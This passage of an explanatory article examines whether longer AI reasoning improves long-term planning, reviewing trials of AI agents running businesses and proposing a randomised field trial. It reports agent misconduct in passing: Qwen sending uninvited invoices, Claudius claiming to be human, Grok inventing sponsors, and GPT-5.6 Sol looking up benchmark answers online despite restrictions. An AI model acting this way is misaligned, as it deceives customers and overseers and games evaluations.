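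A small change to CEO-Bench would measure planning more directly. On day 1, researchers could ask a model to write a complete policy, including fallbacks, and then run that policy for 500 days without calling the model again. The baseline already works this way. Researchers could then compare policies written at low and high effort in many simulated worlds the model had never seen. The difference in final cash would come from the plans alone.

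## What happened when AI systems ran real businesses and projects?

Several companies have given AI systems money and let them do business with real suppliers, customers and employees, who don't follow rules written by a researcher the way simulated suppliers do. These trials lasted from one day to about a year. Most of the results come from the companies that ran the trials, and hardly anyone has repeated a trial under the same conditions.

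### Three days to start a company

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models compete to earn the most by inventing businesses and running them with real customers. In the results from early December 2026, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

| Developer of the model | Businesses | Total sales | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
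| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours. SnipVote names two of the models as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These details are less certain than the losses because language models write SnipVote's summaries. According to one summary, only Claude earned any revenue, but Andon Labs lists a sale by a Google business.

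The OpenAI model sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, and an agent that did nothing would presumably have done better than all fifteen businesses. Anthropic's model made 11 sales, so some people were willing to pay for what it offered. Half of Anthropic's total loss came from one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, and the other four lost about $128 each on average.

A loss after three days is weak evidence about whether a plan is good. The lamp company spends nothing before 1 April, so 77 hours into its plan it would have lost nothing and would rank above all fifteen, whether or not the plan was good. By 31 August it would have spent $110,000 and sold no lamps, even if the whole launch had gone well.

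Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with autonomous agents, reports similar results from its two trials. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of their money, and running the models cost about $2,800 more.

The seven agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors in total. If 2% of visitors to a good new site buy something, 11 visitors will result in no sales 80% of the time. The trial shows that the agents failed to find customers, but not whether anyone would have wanted what they were selling.

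Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check software projects for a fee. When email services limited its messages, it used the payment company Stripe to email strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Its reasoning included the question of whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, followed by the conclusion that it was a legitimate sales action. Staff stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Because the reasoning already contained the right objection and dismissed it, it is hard to say whether longer reasoning would have helped.

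Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the earlier trial, in which the model had 24 hours to grow an iPhone app with 61 users. Bot detectors kept the model off several marketing sites, and some of the payment tools the company supplied did not work. The model then set up a $99.50 campaign that gave 50 testers an incentive to pay for the app.

The agent also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, too often to learn how any price affected sales. The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. A one-day deadline probably encouraged this behaviour, since the agent could gain nothing from a decision that took a week to show results.

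### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for much longer. Claudius, an agent based on Claude, found products, set prices and took special orders from employees. In the first phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

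The second phase went much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop added machines in New York and London. But Anthropic had also changed many things. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with new instructions. It could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. A second agent designed clothing and other branded goods, and a third acted as chief executive.

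Anthropic says the customers, its own employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the shop's results even with the old model.

Anthropic considered a fixed procedure one of the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, it was instructed to check both with its research tools before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

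This is probably the closest any of these trials came to making a model reason more before it made a decision, but the benefit may have come mainly from looking up information.

The chief executive agent was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. It also miscalculated the gap to the quarter's $15,000 revenue target, reporting $12,287.25 on revenue of $2,649.20 when the gap was $12,350.80.

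Only one incident in Anthropic's account involved a commitment that depended on a later price. An employee asked to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The chief executive agent proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, a mid-range estimate of current wholesale prices. The employee would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than the fixed price. Neither agent identified a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

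Even if the contract had been legal, it would have been a poor plan. The agents had researched current prices but couldn't know from those what the price would be in January, and their proposed terms didn't limit the shop's losses. At $1.50 a pound, for example, the shop would have owed $340.

### How much did people help?

According to Fortune (2026), the idea behind the office shop was to let an agent run a business "with no human input". After about a year, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told the magazine he didn't think humans could do much better.

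People did a lot of the work, though. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents in its vending machines make all the business decisions, but Andon Labs staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to involve a person before making a purchase.

Employees also had to intervene when the agents made bad decisions. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another time, an employee convinced Claudius that a vote had made a colleague the shop's real chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reverse the decision. In December 2025, Anthropic said the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

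The shop may have improved by the time Petersson spoke to Fortune six months later. But testing his comparison would require a person running a similar shop with the same tools and customers, and neither he nor Anthropic describes one.

### A store, a café and four radio stations

Andon Labs' most ambitious trial is a shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 to run a retail business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. It also chose the goods, such as books, candles and greeting cards, around the theme of a slower life.

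After four months, the AI-run shop was down $62,000 from its starting $100,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. At that rate, the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months. The rate may fall, however, because a new shop buys its opening stock and equipment early on.

The loss is hard to blame on Luna's planning alone. Four months' rent totals $30,000, so if the loss includes rent, nearly half of it comes from a lease the founders signed. The lease was also the hardest decision to reverse. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and nobody ran a second shop under a human manager for comparison.

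Luna's handling of its staff is clearer evidence of poor planning. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* reports that a scheduling mistake once left the shop unstaffed, and Luna had to write to its employees urgently. Entrepreneur reports that Luna also approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

Luna needed to look only one step ahead to prevent those closures, by checking who else was working that day before it approved the request. Longer reasoning might have prompted that check. But Luna also excused employees for being late 27 times, so it may have been too inclined to agree. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its own shop came from training the models to be helpful. A model that is too inclined to agree could work out that the shop would be empty and still approve the request.

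One employee told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" and that Luna forgot things. Petersson said the experiment showed that businesses shouldn't give AI full control. He was much more positive about the office shop, but that shop mostly repeats small orders, and the agent doesn't have to plan shifts for the people who restock it.

Andon Labs also let AI systems run a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a secondhand summary of the company's work, gives only one result for the café, which is that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it. Even if the café does better now, comparing the two models would be unfair because the GPT model took over a business that Gemini had already set up.

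In a five-month trial, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each ran an online radio station, with $20 and instructions to develop a radio personality and earn money. Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*, citing Business Insider, reports that none of the stations became a sustainable business. Gemini sold one sponsorship for $45, and Grok claimed to have sponsors that did not exist.

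The radio trial was nearly as long as the lamp launch, but with $20, the agents had almost no money to allocate. The trial is therefore better evidence of how agents behave over long periods than of how they allocate money. Within four days, for example, Gemini went from introducing classic rock songs to cheerfully describing disasters, including a cyclone that killed about 500,000 people.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

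The best results come from software projects with good tests. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner reported that AI agents directed by one engineer had ported Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

This kind of project suits agents unusually well. The new version has to do what the old one did, so the old code serves as a detailed specification, and agents can quickly find differences between the two by running tests. The work also doesn't require guessing what customers want or waiting ten weeks for moulds.

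Agents can probably also translate many parts of the program separately, which would make the port more like METR's 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems than a single 1,000-hour task. But the parts still have to work together, so the port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a large project when someone can check the work as it proceeds. Sumner is not a neutral source, since Anthropic, which sells coding agents, bought Bun in December 2025.

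*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents using Claude Opus 4.8 on two unpublished research questions, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two projects are a small sample, and researchers who already have their own answer to a question may be hard to persuade of another. The contrast with Bun still makes sense, because an agent can run its code to find out whether it works but has no such test for whether an experiment answers the question. METR's staff found a similar weakness when they judged models' designs for new evaluations.

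Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of model capability. SnipVote names the same two models in Andon Labs' million-dollar contest, so outdated models don't explain the losses there.

### Why did some projects go better?

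| Trial | Length | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make Me a Million-Bench | About 77 hours | Reportedly left the agents to run the businesses | All 15 businesses lost money |
| Bottleneck Labs, one app | 24 hours | Supplied the app, tools and money | No new revenue |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | 72 hours | Stopped two of the runs | No revenue from customers |
| Project Vend | About a year | Restocked, handled purchases, corrected mistakes | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks |
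| Andon Market | Four months so far | Staffed the shop, reminded the agent of things | Down $62,000 |
| Radio stations | Five months | Intended to leave the agents alone | One $45 sponsorship |
| Bun port | 11 days | One engineer directed the work | Port completed |

Quick, accurate feedback seems to have helped a lot. Tests could catch a mistake in the Bun port soon after an agent made it. Claudius did better once it could always see what its stock had cost, because it could then recognise a loss-making price before selling at it. The agents in the three-day trials had so few customers that they could learn little from them.

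The goals also differed in how precisely they defined success. A port succeeds if it behaves like the original, and tests can detect many of the differences. Bottleneck Labs' instruction to "grow this business as much as possible, now" left the agent to decide what counted as growth, and it tried to buy users. A better instruction for a real business would specify a date, a spending limit and some forbidden methods. The lamp company's brief already includes a date and a spending limit.

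The effect of human supervision is harder to assess. The Bun port and Project Vend had the best outcomes, and in both, people could step in when something went wrong. That is a good reason for the lamp company's owner to supervise an agent closely. But it also means some of the credit belongs to those people, and the published accounts do not show how much.

There are too few cases to separate the effects of these differences. The Bun port had clear goals, quick feedback and an experienced engineer, while the three-day businesses had none. AI developers have also trained their models heavily on software, which could by itself explain part of the contrast.

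None of these trials measures the effect of longer reasoning. Andon Labs compared models from different developers, and Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together. Nobody ran the same business with the same model at two reasoning-effort settings. Researchers can't restart a real shop from its first day, but ZenML reports that Andon Labs has begun copying real environments into simulations so it can repeat its tests.

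Most of the trials are also too short to test a plan for several months. A 72-hour trial ends too soon to show whether a model ordered moulds early enough for a September fair. The office shop, Andon Market and the radio stations ran for long enough, but their agents could change their plans at any time. Luna, for example, could reorder stock or rewrite the staff rules on any day. None of the accounts compares the results with a plan that an agent fixed at the start.

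## What trial would settle the question?

Researchers have compared effort settings on jobs of up to 12 hours, and in the study of AI research ideas, people had three months to carry out each idea. To answer the question in the title, a trial would need to combine the two, with one model planning the same long projects at different effort settings and people then carrying out the plans. The researchers would also need to set a pass mark before they see any results.

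### What professionals ask of a plan

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) lists ten practices that make a project schedule reliable and groups them under four characteristics:

- **Comprehensive.** The schedule lists all the work, including the suppliers', with the time, people and money each step needs.
- **Well constructed.** Every step follows the steps it depends on. The schedule shows the critical path, which is the chain of steps that sets the earliest finishing date, and each step's float, which is how far it can slip without moving that date.
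- **Credible.** The detailed dates agree with the summary dates, and a risk analysis estimates the chance of finishing on time.
- **Controlled.** Someone regularly updates the schedule with actual progress and compares it with the approved original, called the baseline.

If the lamp company's salesperson could start on 1 July instead of 1 June without endangering the fair, that step has 30 days of float. The moulds probably have very little float.

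For the risk analysis, a program runs the schedule thousands of times, each time drawing a different duration for every step from its likely range. In GAO's example, the ordinary schedule has a house finished on 10 February. The simulation gives a 7% chance of finishing by then, a 50% chance by 25 February and a 70% chance by 2 March. The simulated dates are later partly because the project has to wait for the slowest of several parallel jobs, as the lamp launch does for its circuit board, moulds and packaging.

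A risk analysis can be wrong too. GAO analyzed the schedule for a veterans' hospital in Las Vegas that was due on 29 August 2011. Its middle estimate for when the government would accept the building was 1 March 2012, with less than a 1% chance of acceptance by 20 October 2011. The government accepted it on 14 December 2011, 107 days after the due date but 78 days before GAO's middle estimate. GAO says such a simulation shows when a project would finish if its managers did nothing more to reduce the risks, so either the analysis overestimated the delay or the managers reduced the risks.

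Professional schedules don't always meet these standards. In one Coast Guard schedule with 3,920 activities still to do, managers had identified only one risk. In an air traffic schedule, 325 of the 481 remaining activities appeared able to slip by more than 1,000 days without delaying the project's finish. GAO chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such faults are.

The guide also judges only the schedule. The lamp launch could follow all ten practices and still fail because nobody wants the lamp.

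### How often do people's plans hold?

People often believe their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Only 30% finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

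In a second experiment, students were 74% confident that they would finish a piece of academic work on time, and 37% did. In a third, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems in the past.

These were students working mostly alone, but *Backward planning* notes that later research has found the same bias in work tasks. A reasoning model could have the same bias. If its chain of thought mostly describes how the launch will proceed, a longer chain may add detail without making the dates more realistic.

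The record for large projects is worse. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why such projects go wrong, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them from 136 countries, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. He and Dan Gardner give the main results in a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club:

| Standard met | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget | nearly 48% |
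| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

These figures may overstate how badly people plan. Buehler and colleagues point out that the promoters of a large public project may understate its cost and duration to win approval, so the published plan may not be an honest forecast. A lamp launch is also much smaller than a railway, and its owner has less reason to mislead anyone.

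### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's work led to a method called reference class forecasting, which estimates a project's cost or duration from the record of similar projects instead of adding up its steps. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) reports that several countries use it for very large projects, and that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman considered it the most important advice on making forecasts more accurate. It has three steps:

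1. Choose a group of completed projects that resemble the new one.
2. Work out how far they overran.
3. Raise the new estimate by enough to bring the risk of an overrun down to a level the planner accepts.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives a transport example in which 40% of projects overran their budgets by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. The lamp company plans to spend $110,000 and has $10,000 in reserve, or about 9%. If lamp launches overran like these projects, the reserve would be enough in fewer than 40% of cases. For an 80% chance of covering any overrun, the owner would need a reserve of $35,200, or a plan that cost no more than about $91,000.

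The answer depends on the comparison group. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) puts the 80% figure for rail projects at 57%, which would mean a reserve of $62,700. Nobody knows whether a lamp launch resembles either kind of project, and a company making its first lamp has no record of its own.

The method also reduces average bias more than it improves individual forecasts. In their fourth experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked some students to describe how they might finish a new assignment as late as they usually finished such work. Their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of students who weren't given this prompt. But the typical prediction was still off by 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 days without the prompt. Remembering past assignments alone had little effect.

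Even the simplest baseline in the trial should be a strong one. A template that adds a realistic time margin to a standard list of steps might beat a clever plan with optimistic dates.

### Should the pass mark be human or absolute?

The best argument for judging the model against human professionals is that the owner has to get a plan from somewhere. If professionals' plans succeed 60% of the time, requiring 98% would rule out both the model's plan and the product manager's, leaving the owner with no plan. A model that could plan as well as the product manager, but in minutes, would be useful even if both often failed.

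But the owner also has to decide whether to launch at all, and a system that plans as well as a professional could still lose the $120,000. Even with equal success rates, the risks can differ, because a blind spot in a popular model could appear in thousands of companies' plans at once instead of harming only one product manager's clients.

The trial should use both standards because they inform different decisions. The human standard helps the owner choose who writes the plan, and the absolute standard helps the owner decide how far to rely on it. A sensible absolute standard is that at least 90% of projects reach their stated goal by the deadline and within the budget, including its reserve. This can be less strict than METR's 98% because the owner would be watching the launch and could step in.

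The brief has to set the deadline and the budget. Otherwise a planner could pass by asking for two years and a million dollars.

### Four ways to test a plan

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for past projects | Whether forecasts of cost and duration match the record | What would have happened under a different plan |
| Simulation | How a fixed plan performs in hundreds of repeated runs | Whether real customers, staff and suppliers behave that way |
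| Blind expert review | Omissions, impossible dates and fallbacks the company can't afford | Whether the plan would work |
| Randomised field trial | What happens when people follow each plan | Much about any single plan, since luck affects each result |

Testing on past projects takes few resources, but the model's training data may include their outcomes. The Sydney Opera House was supposed to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million, but it opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The training data almost certainly includes both figures. It can also include less famous projects, and removing their names may not be enough to disguise them.

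Leakage could also distort the comparison between effort settings. After Sun and colleagues removed the stored answers from a software benchmark and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9% of tasks at low effort and on 68% at its highest tested setting. In a test on past projects with an open internet connection, the high-effort planner might find more of the outcomes online and so appear to forecast better. Researchers could avoid this by blocking web access and using private company records of projects that ended after the model's training. Such records may leave out projects that the company abandoned early.

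A simulation can test two plans against the same random events. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues gave each part of the simulated world its own random number generator, so with the same seed, market research turns up new customer groups in the same order whatever the agent does elsewhere. Researchers can therefore compare plans seed by seed, with less noise than if each plan had faced different events.

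Expert reviewers overrated the AI research ideas, but they may be too pessimistic about how long a plan will take. In the fifth experiment by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when someone else would finish a task overestimated the time. Reviewers would be more useful if each also gave a probability that the plan would succeed, because researchers could later check those probabilities against the results of a field trial.

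Only the field trial shows what happens when companies carry out a plan. It has to assign plans at random, because well-run companies might otherwise choose longer reasoning and make it look more effective than it is.

### The trial

The trial needs projects that several teams can carry out separately from the same brief. For example, six teams could each launch the same lamp at a different regional fair, a charity could open repair workshops in six similar towns, or a college could start the same evening course at six sites. The researchers collect 120 such briefs, each for a project of about six months, and find six similar teams for each brief.

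Six planners then write a plan for every brief:

| Planner | What it works with |
|---|---|
| Model at low effort | The brief |
| Model at high effort | The brief |
| Model at low effort, with enquiries | The brief, web search and email |
| Model at low effort, with many drafts | The brief; the model picks one of its drafts |
| Professional | The brief, two working days and any enquiries they would normally make |
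| Template | A standard list of steps, with durations and a margin taken from past projects |

All the planners use the same version of the model, and the low-effort and high-effort planners have no tools. One planner can make enquiries, which controls for extra actions, and another writes many drafts, which controls for extra attempts. Each of these two may use as much computation as the high-effort planner.

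Unlike the high-effort planner, the professional may phone suppliers, so the comparison between them is unequal. This is deliberate, because the professional's plan represents what the owner could get by hiring a person instead. It is fairer to compare the professional with the model that can make enquiries.

An editor puts all six plans into the same format and length without changing their content, and the researchers assign the plans to teams at random. Neither the teams nor the people who measure the results know who wrote each plan.

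For 80 of the briefs, the plans are frozen so that the trial tests the original plan. The team follows the plan and its written fallbacks, and departs from them only if a step is illegal, unsafe or impossible. For the other 40, the planner receives the team's records every month and revises the rest of the plan with the same resources as before, which is closer to how companies work.

The researchers keep every version of the plan and log each departure from it. They measure cost and delay against the original brief because GAO warns that replacing a baseline normally erases the record of earlier delays. The 2010 US Census stayed on schedule under this kind of control, with senior managers approving even corrections of known errors.

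### What to measure

- **Cost:** what the team spent, as a share of the budget.
- **Delay:** the number of days after the deadline.
- **Goal reached:** whether the project did what the brief asked, such as selling 200 lamps within three months of the fair.
- **Forecasts:** whether the plan's own predictions came true.

A project can be finished without achieving its goal, so the trial needs to measure the two separately. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), which uses data on 2,062 large projects, reports that new railways carried 34% fewer passengers on average than planners had forecast.

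To test forecasting, each planner gives its plan's probability of passing, along with a date and a cost that the plan has an 80% chance of meeting. If a planner's dates are well calibrated, about 64 of its 80 frozen projects should finish by those dates. The probabilities of passing can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. If the launch fails, a planner that gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one that gave it 60% scores 0.36. A planner can therefore score well on a nearly impossible brief by giving it a low probability of passing.

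An abandoned project counts as a failure. Otherwise the worst plans, the ones that made teams give up, would disappear from the results.

The researchers also have to name the main comparison in advance, which is between the pass rates of the high-effort and low-effort planners on frozen plans. Six planners make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on four measures gives 60 comparisons. If none of the planners differed, about three of the 60 would still look significant at the usual 5% level.

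### How many projects?

If a planner succeeds in all n of its projects, the lowest true success rate p compatible with this result at the 95% level satisfies pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes without a failure | True success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 149 | 98% |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time takes 29 successful runs with no failures, so the three runs per model in CEO-Bench are far too few.

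A test with 29 projects is harsh, though, because one piece of bad luck fails a good planner. A larger trial can allow a few failures and still support the same claim:

| Projects | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 80 | 3 | 43% | 92% |

If each planner were tested on 80 frozen projects, one that succeeds 98% of the time would usually pass, but one that succeeds 95% of the time would fail more often than not. Giving the second planner an 80% chance of passing would take about 180 projects. The researchers must fix the number of projects beforehand. If they stopped as soon as a planner had 29 successes in a row, one that wasn't good enough would have many chances to pass by luck.

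Comparing two planners takes a different calculation. If their true pass rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of projects each needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Low effort | High effort | Projects per planner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 36 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 60% | 75% | 150 |
| 70% | 80% | 291 |

Eighty projects per planner are enough to detect an improvement from 60% to 80%. The 40 revised projects per planner could reveal only a very large difference.

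Measuring delay in days gives more information than recording pass or fail. Suppose delays typically vary by 30 days (the standard deviation) and high effort reduces the average delay by 10 days. Detecting that difference would take 142 projects per planner if every project had a different brief. If both planners work from the same briefs, and the brief accounts for half of the variation in delay, 71 pairs of projects are enough.

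These calculations assume that the briefs are a fair sample of the projects the claim covers. A trial of repair workshops and evening courses would provide little evidence about building hospitals, however many it included.

### Cost, time and outdated models

If six planners each take on all 120 briefs, the trial needs 720 projects. At $120,000 each, the lamp company's figure, they would cost $86.4 million. At $20,000 each, they would cost $14.4 million, and the charities and colleges might have spent much of that anyway. Paying the professionals for the 1,920 hours their first plans would take is a small part of the cost.

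A cheaper version could keep only the frozen plans and drop the template and the many-drafts control. It would require 320 projects and cost $6.4 million at the lower price. But if high effort produced better results, the trial wouldn't show whether several quick drafts would have done as well.

If every project started together, the trial would take about 11 months: two to recruit teams and write plans, six to carry them out, and three for late finishers and for measuring the goals. Recruiting 720 teams at once would be hard, so two years is more realistic. By then, developers will probably have replaced the model several times.

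If the developer withdraws the model during the trial, the frozen plans already written are unaffected, because the model writes each one before its project starts. The revised plans need the same model every month, so the researchers would need either an open-weight model that they could run themselves or a developer's promise to keep the version available.

The results would still describe an old model. To make them useful for newer models, the researchers should also run two quick tests on the same plans before the field results are in. Experts would estimate each plan's probability of success, and the researchers would simulate the plans that can be simulated. If either test predicts which plans succeed, other researchers can use it on each new model. If a test fails to predict this, that would be a reason to distrust it for newer models too.

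Newer models could also forecast the projects' costs and dates while the work is under way, as long as the briefs and progress reports stay private.

### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| High effort beats low effort and both controls | Longer reasoning itself improves plans |
| High effort beats low effort, but enquiries do as well or better | Spend the extra money on finding things out |
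| High effort beats low effort, but many drafts do as well | Extra computation helps, but it doesn't have to be one long chain |
| High effort wins with frozen plans but not with revised ones | Longer reasoning matters most when decisions are hard to undo |
| The template matches every other planner | A realistic margin is worth more than a detailed plan |
| The model matches the professionals, and both fall short of 90% | The model can replace the professional, but the owner still needs a larger reserve or close supervision |
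| Every planner passes 90% | The briefs were too easy to separate the planners |

If high-effort and low-effort plans each succeeded in 60% of 80 projects, the true difference in success rates could still be up to about 15 percentage points in either direction. That result would rule out a much larger benefit from high effort, but a benefit within that margin could still be worth paying for, since a high-effort plan costs so little compared with the project. The same margin would apply if the AI's plans and the professionals' plans succeeded equally often.

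High effort might also improve the forecasts without improving the success rate. Plans would then fail as often as before, but the owner would have a more accurate estimate of the odds. On 1 March, before the company has spent anything, learning that the launch has only a 40% chance of success could be more useful than a slightly better schedule.
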